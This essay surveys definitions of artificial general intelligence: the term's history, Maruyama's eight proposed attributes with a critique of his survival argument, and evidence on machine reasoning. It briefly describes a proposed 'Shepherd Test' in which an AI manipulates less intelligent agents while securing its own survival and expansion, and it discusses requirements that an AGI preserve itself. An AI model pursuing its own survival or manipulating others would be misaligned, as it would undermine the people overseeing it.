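# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the attributes proposed for it

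## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks that are new to it. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one task or a small set of tasks, however well it does them. As of December 2026, no definition of AGI was generally accepted. Researchers differ over how wide the range of tasks must be and how well the system must perform across it, and some also require other attributes, such as a body. In *Pathways to AGI*, a study of how commercial AI took its present form, Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out that many definitions come from companies that sell AI systems. They suggest that a company's definition tends to be hard to separate from whatever its own model does best.

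### Narrow and general

A system can be superhuman at one task and still be narrow. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it cannot interpret a sentence. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was also superhuman and narrow. So is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* ranks AlphaFold above all human scientists at that task. Fletcher and Khan add Google's search engine, which has been better than any single person at recalling facts for at least a decade, though nobody has described it as AGI.

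A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word of a passage. By repeatedly predicting the next word, it can write an answer, a translation or software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models.

Discussions of AGI often confuse generality with level of ability. George Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* separates the two by comparing calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first language models, which were general though "barely articulate". A single language model can draft a letter to a landlord, explain a point of tax law and look for the mistake in a spreadsheet formula, though its makers built no separate part for any of these tasks. Early models did most of them badly.

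Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does them. They can vary independently. For example, making a calculator faster raises its level but not its breadth.

Breadth and level of performance are also matters of degree. Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, concedes that the word "general" is awkward because every real system has limits and is better at some problems than others, so none will ever be totally general. The same is true of people. Somebody therefore has to decide how broad a system must be, and how well it must perform, to count as AGI, and much of the argument about AGI is over those two thresholds.

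### Where the term came from

The ambition to build artificial general intelligence predates the term. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that machines would, "in a visible future", be able to handle the same range of problems to which people had applied their minds. His most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

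Histories often date that sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) supports the earlier date. It quotes a nearly identical forecast from an essay Simon wrote in 1960, that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would have the technical capability to take over every human function in organizations.

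The one-line version of Simon's prediction omits his distinction between what machines would be able to do and what employers would use them for. He settled the second question by comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he wrote, the share of bookkeepers in the workforce should fall and the share of stenographers should rise, even though the computer is faster than both. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level machines. Langlois's reading, that Simon predicted the full ability but only a partial use of it, fits the text better. Definitions of AGI still differ on whether a machine qualifies by being able to do any job or by having taken the jobs.

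Some of the early optimism came from a belief, described in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The first AI researchers thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, so that solving one hard task would lead to general ability. This did not happen, and during the 1970s the field turned from general problem-solvers to expert systems, a form of narrow AI that applies specialists' knowledge to a single kind of job. By 1986 one of these, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring customers' computer orders.

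The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that people limit industrial production and military operations because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human intelligence. Only the last condition seems to have mattered much to him. He wrote that the systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, so long as they could replace people in work that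 ranged from managing a mine to planning a battle.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase, and it was later coined again independently. In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with a research institute concerned with AI risk. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

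The date to cite for the book is 2007, the copyright year in the publisher's record. The same record dates the hardcover to 30 November 2006, and Goertzel remembers the book appearing in 2005. In it, Goertzel and Pennachin set out to "christen" a body of research that, they wrote, had never had a name. This research differed from ordinary AI research in explicitly aiming to engineer general intelligence, and to do so soon. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

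Companies later adopted their own definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has said it is commonly seen as the point at which AI matches people at all tasks. By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it, the term had moved, according to Musser, from technical papers to influencing trillions of dollars of investment.

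Fletcher and Khan treat the company definitions as political instruments, which direct attention to some abilities and away from others and help to justify a business model. Their suspicion is fair, but academics also have an interest in how intelligence is defined. A research group's definition guides what it builds and which failures it worries about, and Fletcher and Khan themselves cite the AI researcher Pei Wang's remark that definitions are the "cornerstone of a research paradigm".

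### Superintelligence and "strong AI"

People confuse two related ideas with AGI. One is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans across most intellectual tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good described an early version in 1965, the "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Superintelligence is as broad as AGI but performs at a much higher level. Goertzel and the other early users of the term "AGI" expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

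Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Gubrud made the argument behind this confusion in 1997. A computer that could reason through problems as a person does would not tire and would have immediate access to calculators and databases. Its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of education. A machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would therefore probably surpass human capability. This is a good reason to expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, but not to use one word for both. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that is broad but mediocre, as the first language models were.

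The other related term is "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, as some writers still do. Goertzel objected that the phrase implies everything else is "weak AI", which he thought needlessly rude to the builders of a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers were already using it. John Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, and not just behave as if it had one.

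That thesis concerns understanding and consciousness, whereas most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. Even if a machine could do every job in an office, Searle's question would remain open. Some definitions do require inner states, but that requirement needs a separate argument.

### Four kinds of definition

Most proposals fall into one of four kinds, or combine them.

- A list of attributes names the properties that an AGI must have, as Yoshihiro Maruyama did in 2020 with eight of them.
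- A formula turns intelligence into a quantity, as when Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007 equated it with an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments.
- A comparison with human abilities sets the bar at what people can do, as Google DeepMind's definition does.
- An economic effect sets the bar at what happens to work or output, for example the share of paid jobs that AI can take over.

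OpenAI's definition mixes the last two, since it compares machines with humans but only on work that somebody will pay for.

The comparison with people is surprisingly loose, though it looks the most natural of the four. Fletcher and Khan ask whether the machine has to equal the best human at each task, one picked at random, or the average; whether it must match that person or do better; and whether it must do so on all tasks, most, or only some. Together, these choices allow eighteen readings of the definition, before anyone has said how to measure ability at a single task.

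An operational definition closes such gaps by giving a procedure for deciding whether the term applies. Defining a fever as "a reading of 38°C or more on this thermometer" is operational, while defining it as "a high body temperature" is not. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed something similar for "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI. His "Economic Turing Test" is named after Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. In Mann's version, an AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Under his definition, transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved. The test could be run, though one can dispute whether it measures the right thing.

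A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An example is a set of five hundred exam questions, scored by the percentage answered correctly. A score can establish whether a system is AGI only if there is a pass mark and a reason to think that the questions represent intellectual work in general. Fletcher and Khan doubt that they usually do, because benchmarks mostly contain well-specified problems, while people often show intelligence when goals conflict and information is missing. A high score may also reflect heavy preparation for tasks of a known type.

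### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition for AGI is one that every AGI must meet, and a sufficient condition is one that only AGIs meet. The ability to learn new tasks is a plausible necessary condition, but it can hardly be sufficient, because rats also learn new tasks.

A system that has a property but plainly is not AGI refutes the claim that the property is sufficient for AGI. Deep Blue refuted the early hope about chess, which was close to such a claim. Agüera y Arcas now makes a similar claim for language. He calls it an "AGI-complete" task, one that opens the way to everything else once mastered, because predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser objects that language is a separate faculty in humans, because people who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas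 replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. He could also have replied that the brain-damage cases show only that people don't need language for those other abilities, which doesn't contradict his claim that language is sufficient for them in machines.

Claims that a property is necessary for AGI are harder to test, because refuting one requires an AGI that lacks the property, and no machine is universally accepted as an AGI. People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and they have bodies, emotions and many other traits that a machine may or may not need. For now, anyone who lists such a trait as a requirement has to defend it by argument.

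## Which eight attributes did Maruyama propose, and why?

In *The Conditions of Artificial General Intelligence*, Maruyama (2020) proposed, and gave reasons for, eight requirements: logic, autonomy, resilience, integrity, morality, emotion, embodiment and embeddedness. He called them a "first approximation" and warned that some might be so strong that they would exclude a genuine AGI, and others so weak that a system could meet them and still be far from one. He nevertheless writes that an AGI "must" have nearly everything on the list.

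Maruyama used "AGI" to mean general-purpose AI that one could in principle apply to any intelligent task. He did not forecast when it would arrive. He noted that Herbert Simon's optimism had proved wrong, as had the pessimism of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that AI would never drive a car.

### Logic

Maruyama thinks an AGI needs logic, by which he means both deduction, which draws conclusions from general principles, and inductive learning, which draws them from data. For example, we use deduction to conclude that a particular square has four equal sides because all squares do, and induction to expect the next swan to be white after seeing a thousand white ones. He requires both because people rely on both in science and in everyday life. He allows that a machine might think purely by intuition or emotion and be intelligent in some way, but he would not call it an AGI.

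He then assigns deduction to Symbolic AI, which reasons by explicit rules, and induction to Statistical AI, which learns patterns from data. The two schools had disagreed for years. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that statistical models of language were successful engineering but gave scientists no insight into the underlying principles. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, replied that languages are products of evolution and cultural accident with no eternal ideal form, so only probabilistic models can describe them. Maruyama thinks Norvig was right on at least one point, because he showed that statistical methods could solve a problem Chomsky had thought they could not. Maruyama still wants to combine the schools, and offers a practical, a philosophical and a scientific argument for doing so.

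The practical argument for combining Statistical and Symbolic AI is that hybrids had already beaten the best existing methods on some prediction and classification tasks. Statistical AI is good at recognising patterns, and Symbolic AI is good at reasoning and checking. Adding a symbolic part might also make an opaque statistical system easier to explain.

The philosophical argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who separated sensibility, through which the mind receives impressions of objects, from understanding and reason, with which it forms concepts and thinks about them. Maruyama matches sensibility to Statistical AI, which can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, and understanding and reason to Symbolic AI. A rational being needs all of these faculties, so an AGI needs both kinds of AI.

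Maruyama's scientific argument draws on physics. Einstein built general relativity from the top down, starting from a principle about the form physical laws must take, while physicists built quantum theory largely from the bottom up, starting from experimental data. A machine that could do science in general would have to use both approaches.

The Kantian and scientific arguments are good reasons to want a machine that can both deduce and learn, but they don't show that deduction requires a separate symbolic component. A statistical system might learn from examples how to deduce, and it would take experiments to find out whether it can.

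### Autonomy, resilience and integrity

For Maruyama, an autonomous agent chooses and acts on the basis of its own internal goals or desires. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes between weak and strong autonomy. A system with weak autonomy chooses its own means to a goal that somebody else has set, as a satnav picks the route but not the destination. A system with strong autonomy also sets its own goals and values. Maruyama requires something close to strong autonomy. His main reason is that an agent without spontaneity only processes the information it receives, so it cannot be creative, and he regards creativity as integral to intelligence. He also points out that people often have to decide when the available information doesn't settle the matter, and then something internal has to determine the choice.

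Maruyama thinks autonomy involves some self-awareness and an ability to explain one's reasons for acting, but does not require consciousness or free will. An AGI could be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves intelligently in every way but has no inner experience.

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Maruyama applies it to both hardware and software, so an AGI should recover from physical damage as well as from bugs and mistaken beliefs. Because the system has to recover by itself, he counts self-organisation as part of resilience. Self-organisation, for him, includes growing, changing one's own ideas and reproducing.

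Reproduction is a surprising item on the list. Maruyama includes it because he sees science as a collective effort over many generations, since one life can be too short to solve the hardest problems. This argument is weaker for machines, because a machine that doesn't age could work on the same problem for centuries. Even among people, science passes from one generation to the next mainly through teaching and writing, and many scientists have had no children.

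Maruyama uses "integrity" to mean the integration of different abilities in one system, as in the human brain. Maruyama's example is chess boxing, in which two opponents alternate rounds of chess and boxing. The AI of 2020 could play many board games superbly but not chess boxing. An integrated system would also adapt to entirely new problems, pose problems of its own and improve its own program. It would process much of its surroundings unconsciously, which Maruyama thinks is how people avoid the "frame problem", the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to the task at hand.

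Much of the integrity attribute is the same as generality. The usual meaning of AGI already implies that it must adapt to new problems, so that requirement needs no separate defence. Integrity adds the requirement that the abilities work together in one system. A collection of separate narrow programs would not meet this requirement, even if each was excellent at its own job and together they covered every job.

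### Morality and emotion

Maruyama argues that an AGI must be able to simulate moral judgement. He says that people make decisions under moral constraints and that society would fall into disorder without them, so morality helps people survive. Researchers had also found human-like biases in the word associations that software learned from ordinary text, and he says an AI with no moral constraints might strengthen such prejudices.

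Maruyama includes emotion only because morality may depend on it. Kant grounded morality in reason, whereas David Hume grounded it in sentiment, especially sympathy. Maruyama doesn't choose between them, but argues that if morality presupposes emotion, an AGI must be able to simulate emotional judgements. A reader who agrees with Kant can therefore drop emotion from the list and accept the rest of Maruyama's argument.

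Maruyama accepts simulation for both conditions. He would use a "moral Turing test", which infers morality from good behaviour, and he does not require real feeling because nobody knows what consciousness consists of. The two conditions are therefore much easier to meet than their names suggest, since a machine that reliably made the same judgements as a kind person could pass both without caring about anybody.

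### Embodiment, embeddedness and survival

Embodiment is having a body, and embeddedness is interacting continually with an environment. Maruyama mentions that philosophers and roboticists have several arguments that intelligence needs both, but he uses his own. He argues that humans are intelligent because intelligence helped them to survive, and that it is their main advantage over other animals. Survival makes little sense for something without a body, and it always involves an environment, so if an AGI must survive, it must be both embodied and embedded.

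Maruyama calls the underlying idea the "intelligence-for-survival" view, and he appeals to survival in defending every attribute except logic. Resilient agents recover from what would otherwise destroy them. Agents without autonomy would, he writes, "easily be killed by others". Morality keeps a society from collapsing, and life as a whole is an integrated task, like chess boxing.

He proposed two tests based on the same idea. The survival Turing test defines intelligence as the ability to survive and measures it by the level of survival. It applies to individuals or groups, while the civilization Turing test applies only to groups. A group passes the second test if its members can build a civilization that holds together, and a higher level of civilization indicates a more intelligent group. He included the civilization test because he thought researchers had neglected group intelligence,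 and because one clever individual does little for the survival of a whole species or population of machines.

They resemble Turing's original test only in judging a machine by what it does. Someone could run Turing's test in an afternoon, but Maruyama doesn't say where the machine must survive, for how long, or against what. A file copied onto a million computers is very hard to destroy, but it would be odd to call it intelligent for that reason.

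If the civilization test requires a group to have actually formed a civilization, it gives the wrong verdict on early humans. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), an exchange about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the biologist Mayr dates the large brain of modern humans to within the last 300,000 years and counts at least twenty civilizations, all in the last 10,000 years. For most of the time that people have had such brains, no group of them had formed a civilization. The best defence is that the test concerns what a group is *able* to do. The astronomer Sagan used a similar defence for the Aztecs, who never built a radio telescope but might have done so with a few more centuries if the Spanish had not conquered them. This defence avoids the wrong verdict on early humans, but an examiner could then detect the ability only by waiting for thousands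 of years.

### Does the argument from survival work?

Put in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Humans became intelligent because intelligence helped them to survive.
2. Intelligence is therefore for survival, and an agent that cannot survive is not intelligent enough to be an AGI.
3. So an AGI must be able to survive.
4. Survival takes a body, an environment, some power of recovery and some independence from other agents. A society also needs morality to stay in order.
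5. So an AGI must have all of these.

The history in step 1 is plausible but disputed. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has proposed that the human brain evolved through sexual selection, the process behind the peacock's tail. According to Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II*, he argues that our ancestors found intelligence attractive and chose mates who had it. If Miller is right, intelligence spread at least partly because it attracted mates, whether or not it also helped people survive.

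Among living people, those with higher intelligence do tend to live longer. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) followed 66,616 people who were born in Scotland in 1936 and took an intelligence test at school when they were about 11. They made up nearly nine-tenths of everyone born there that year. Over the next 68 years, each additional standard deviation of test score (15 points on the usual IQ scale) was associated with about a 20% lower risk of death. About 65% of the top-scoring fifth reached 79, compared with about 45% of the bottom fifth. The trend held across the whole range of scores and was slightly stronger in women.

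It is less clear that intelligence caused the longer lives. Brighter children grow up to smoke less and have better-paid jobs, which fits Maruyama's view, since these are ways thinking might keep a person alive. But Čukić and colleagues also discuss the possibility that a high score is a sign of a "better put together" body, one that is healthier all round, brain included. In that case, clever people may live longer for reasons other than their cleverness. They cite a study of twins that attributed 85–95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes.

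Comparisons between species give Maruyama some support. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that mammals which survived the extinctions of the last ice age and its aftermath had larger brains than extinct mammals of similar body size. However, brain size is only a rough proxy for intelligence, and brains use a lot of the body's resources. *Nematode mind*, a review of learning in worms, cites studies that link learning and memory to slower development, lower fertility and shorter life. These drawbacks are not universal. *What are the costs of learning?* found that parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long as ordinary ones, at least in comfortable laboratory conditions. The wasps gradually lost this ability once they were no longer bred for it, which suggests that fast learning has a small hidden disadvantage.

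I take all this to mean that intelligence often helps an animal survive but has drawbacks that vary with the animal, which wouldn't surprise a biologist.

#### Bacteria

Maruyama's tests depend on the stronger claim that whatever survives better is more intelligent. Bacteria are a counterexample. In Mayr and Sagan, Mayr points out that for about two billion years life on Earth consisted only of bacteria and similar simple cells, and none of their many lineages led to intelligence in that time. He guesses that as many as 50 billion species have existed, of which one became intelligent enough to found a civilization. The rest, he says, "get along fine without high intelligence". Philosophy Now's *The Astrobiological Cat* adds that bacteria survive planetary catastrophes, while human cleverness creates new ways to die out, such as nuclear war.

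Sagan replied that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". He put the chance that an asteroid or comet would destroy civilization in the next century at about one in 2,000, so any civilization that means to last must learn to find and deflect such objects, which the dinosaurs could not do. Mayr answered that if being smart were better, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart too. That doesn't follow, because a trait can be very useful and still rare if it is hard to acquire. Mayr himself offers this as one of two explanations for the rarity of high intelligence, the other being that natural selection does not favour it.

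The trouble is therefore that bacteria do so well without intelligence, not that intelligence is rare. Whether bacteria are intelligent is itself disputed. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, reviews evidence that they have capacities which fall under the concept of cognition, and *The Less Expensive Choice* uses the word "intelligence" for their ability to sense their surroundings, integrate the information and respond coherently. *Cell consciousness*, a dissenting article, objects that many bacterial responses rely on a simple two-step chemical pathway, and that most of these pathways operate separately, with no common decision-making. The dispute hardly matters to Maruyama's argument, because even if bacteria are a little intelligent, a test is flawed if it ranks them above people because they will outlast people.

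A more promising reply is to consider how a species survives as well as whether it does. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this idea, though not to defend Maruyama. In its "Survival Game", a population of N individuals queues outside a room. Each goes in and answers a question, and dies if the answer is wrong. Let X be the number who fail before someone answers correctly. The species survives if X is less than N, but its intelligence depends only on X, with fewer failures meaning higher intelligence.

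Bacteria now get the expected result. When an antibiotic hits a colony of a billion cells, the colony may survive because a single cell happens to carry the right mutation. The colony passes, but with an enormous X. A chemist who finds a working drug on the tenth attempt has an X of nine.

Since X varies from one problem to the next, Zhan and colleagues use its average, E(X), and its variance, Var(X), to define three levels:

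- Limited: E(X) and Var(X) are both infinite.
- Capable: E(X) is finite but Var(X) is infinite.
- Autonomous: both are finite.

"Infinite" here means roughly as many attempts as it would take to try every possible answer blindly. In practice, the classification depends on how quickly long runs of failure become rare. If the probability of x failures falls in proportion to 1/x^α, the subject is Limited when α is 2 or less, Capable when it is above 2 and up to 3, and Autonomous when it is above 3. A Capable subject usually succeeds, but occasionally fails for so long that somebody has to supervise it.

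This gives survival a measure and thresholds, which Maruyama does not provide, but the test no longer measures literal survival. Zhan and colleagues ran it on image classifiers, search engines and language models, and counted wrong guesses as failures. A program with no body and no ability to recover can reach the Autonomous level, so the change that deals with bacteria also removes Maruyama's reason for requiring a body.

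(Their results for AI in early 2025 were gloomy. They placed most systems at the Limited level on language and projected that general language tasks would need a model with 10^26 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But for such tasks they counted how many guesses a model ranked above one human-written reference answer, so a good answer in other words counted as a failure. The projection is a poor guide to what language models can do.)

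#### What a trait is for, and what it is

The list of attributes requires every AGI to be able to survive, so a counterexample would have to be something intelligent that cannot survive. Bacteria are not a counterexample, because they survive without being intelligent.

The argument is weakest in the move from step 1 to step 2. The reason a trait evolved need not be part of what the trait is. Eyes evolved because seeing helped animals survive, but a camera records images and does nothing to survive. A mathematician on life support who proves a theorem is intelligent, however little she could do to keep herself alive. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses a similar case, an oracle that gives accurate answers but only when asked. Its defenders say that it need not have goals of its own to count as intelligent. The article's critic wants a fuller argument than they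 give, and the case does little more than state the disagreement about autonomy. It is a stronger objection to requiring survival, because it is hard to see why the oracle's answers would be less intelligent if it were easy to unplug.

Maruyama partly answers the case of the mathematician by saying that survival concerns the species as well as the individual, since she belongs to a species that survives by using its intelligence. But if it is enough for the group to survive, two of his eight attributes, resilience and autonomy, are no longer requirements for an individual AGI.

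He could also say that we define some things by their function. A heart is an organ for pumping blood, and perhaps intelligence is likewise an ability for staying alive. This is the best conceptual reply, but I doubt it establishes his conclusion. A failing heart is still a heart, so having a function is different from performing it well. A machine's functions also come from the people who build it, so if they built it to prove theorems, its intelligence is for proving theorems.

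Maruyama says that a body and an environment are preconditions for AGI if the ability to survive is an integral part of it. This conditional claim is correct, though nearly trivial. The objection damages the unconditional versions, which appear in his remarks on resilience and in the two tests.

One could drop the claim about meaning and argue instead that a machine has to struggle to survive in order to *become* generally intelligent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes an argument of this type. It starts from two conditions taken from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, that an embodied agent is part of its environment and that it drifts towards death unless it acts to prevent this. Such an agent needs a drive to maintain itself and to preserve its future ability to do so. Among other agents, it also has to model their bodies and needs as well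 as its own, which is supposed to lead it to care for them. Engineers could test this by building such agents and seeing whether they generalise better. Even if they do, the result would be about how to make an AGI, and a system that became equally general some other way would still count as one.

### What the paper leaves out

Maruyama gives no thresholds for his attributes. People, for example, recover from some injuries and not others, but he doesn't say how resilient an AGI must be, or how autonomous. He also gives no way to measure the attributes, beyond "levels" of survival and civilization that he doesn't explain. Two researchers who accepted his list could therefore disagree about whether a given system was an AGI.

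He also never claims that the eight conditions together are sufficient, and the opening warning suggests that he would not. Only some of the conditions keep a rat from being a general intelligence of the kind he has in mind. It lacks deductive logic and morality, and its ability to take on new problems is limited. But it has goals of its own, heals, breeds, feels fear, and has a body and a habitat. These other conditions don't separate a rat from a physicist. They matter only for ruling out machines, and they rely most heavily on the argument from survival.

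The list seems to have had little influence. Maruyama cited it in his own later work on whether an AI could be a moral agent. Zhan and colleagues, whose test most resembles Maruyama's survival test, review twelve earlier proposals, starting with Turing's, but do not include Maruyama's.

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) later used an AI's survival very differently, as part of a "Shepherd Test" proposed in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*. An AI would meet the test by nurturing, manipulating and using less intelligent agents while managing its own survival and expansion. The name refers to the way people care for animals and also exploit them. The researchers describe meeting the test as a potentially dangerous threshold.

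## Must a general intelligence have logic, autonomy, resilience and integration?

Maruyama justified most of the attributes on his list by appealing to survival, but there are better arguments for these four. Since 2020, researchers have also gathered much evidence about machines that seem to have them. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "autonomy" and "resilience" each cover several abilities, and an AGI may need one of those abilities without needing the rest.

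### Logic

A general system has to deal with problems unlike any it has met, and deduction is a reliable way to do so. Someone who understands long multiplication can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, which they could not do by memorising products. A machine that only imitated reasoning would presumably do well on familiar problems but fail on unfamiliar ones of the same form.

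People are generally intelligent without being especially logical. Most lose their place in a long calculation without pen and paper, and many accept a bad argument because they like its conclusion. A definition of AGI can therefore require that a system follow a chain of reasoning to a new conclusion and find the faulty step in a bad one, with whatever aids a person would use, but it can't require flawless deduction.

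Researchers disagree about whether learned models can do even that. In *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, a review of AGI research, Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argued that systems that predict the next word capture surface patterns but struggle with abstraction and causes. They attributed this to the systems' design, which they thought neither more data nor further training would fix, and favoured hybrids that combine learned networks with explicit rules. One result they cite fits poorly with this view. The language model GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of number puzzles when it wrote out a single line of reasoning, and 74% when a procedure called Tree of Thoughts let the same network explore several lines and backtrack.

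#### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment on the question came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied "reasoning models", language models that write out long working before they answer. Models may have met the questions in ordinary maths exams during training, so the researchers used four puzzles that they could make larger while the rules stayed the same:

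- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, in at least (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
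- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote out less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Even when the question included the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that the models only had to carry out the steps, they still failed at about the same size.

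*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake in *The Illusion of Thinking*. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. Lawsen also attributed the models' failures on Tower of Hanoi to the length of the answer. Four models nearly always succeeded when asked for a short program to solve the puzzle with fifteen disks, which takes 32,767 moves, although Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

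In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and noted that most models had failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also showed that the Tower of Hanoi failures began long before the models reached their output limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255. Lawsen argues that models cut long solutions short before the output limit forces them to, but that would better explain an unfinished list than an illegal move.

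Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more errors per move as the puzzle grew, so random slips at a constant rate don't alone explain its failures. A constant rate that put the first error near move 40 would let the model finish the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but it almost always finished them.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer no longer mattered much, and the model still faltered at around eight disks. It easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and the three-pair version that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

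The Apple experiment's conclusion therefore holds for Tower of Hanoi but is largely wrong for River Crossing. The experiment showed that models of early 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably, a defect in reasoning that people share. The program for fifteen disks is weak evidence that the models can reason, because they may have recalled it from one of the many textbooks that print it. A better test would be a hard problem whose solution no textbook contains.

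#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

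Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from what came before. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted every step. For *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also checked a shortened version of 76,000 lines.

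It is unclear how much of the reasoning was Claude's. In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises the steering and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. He may be right, but Claude could still have done the deductions, as a doctoral student does after a supervisor suggests the approach.

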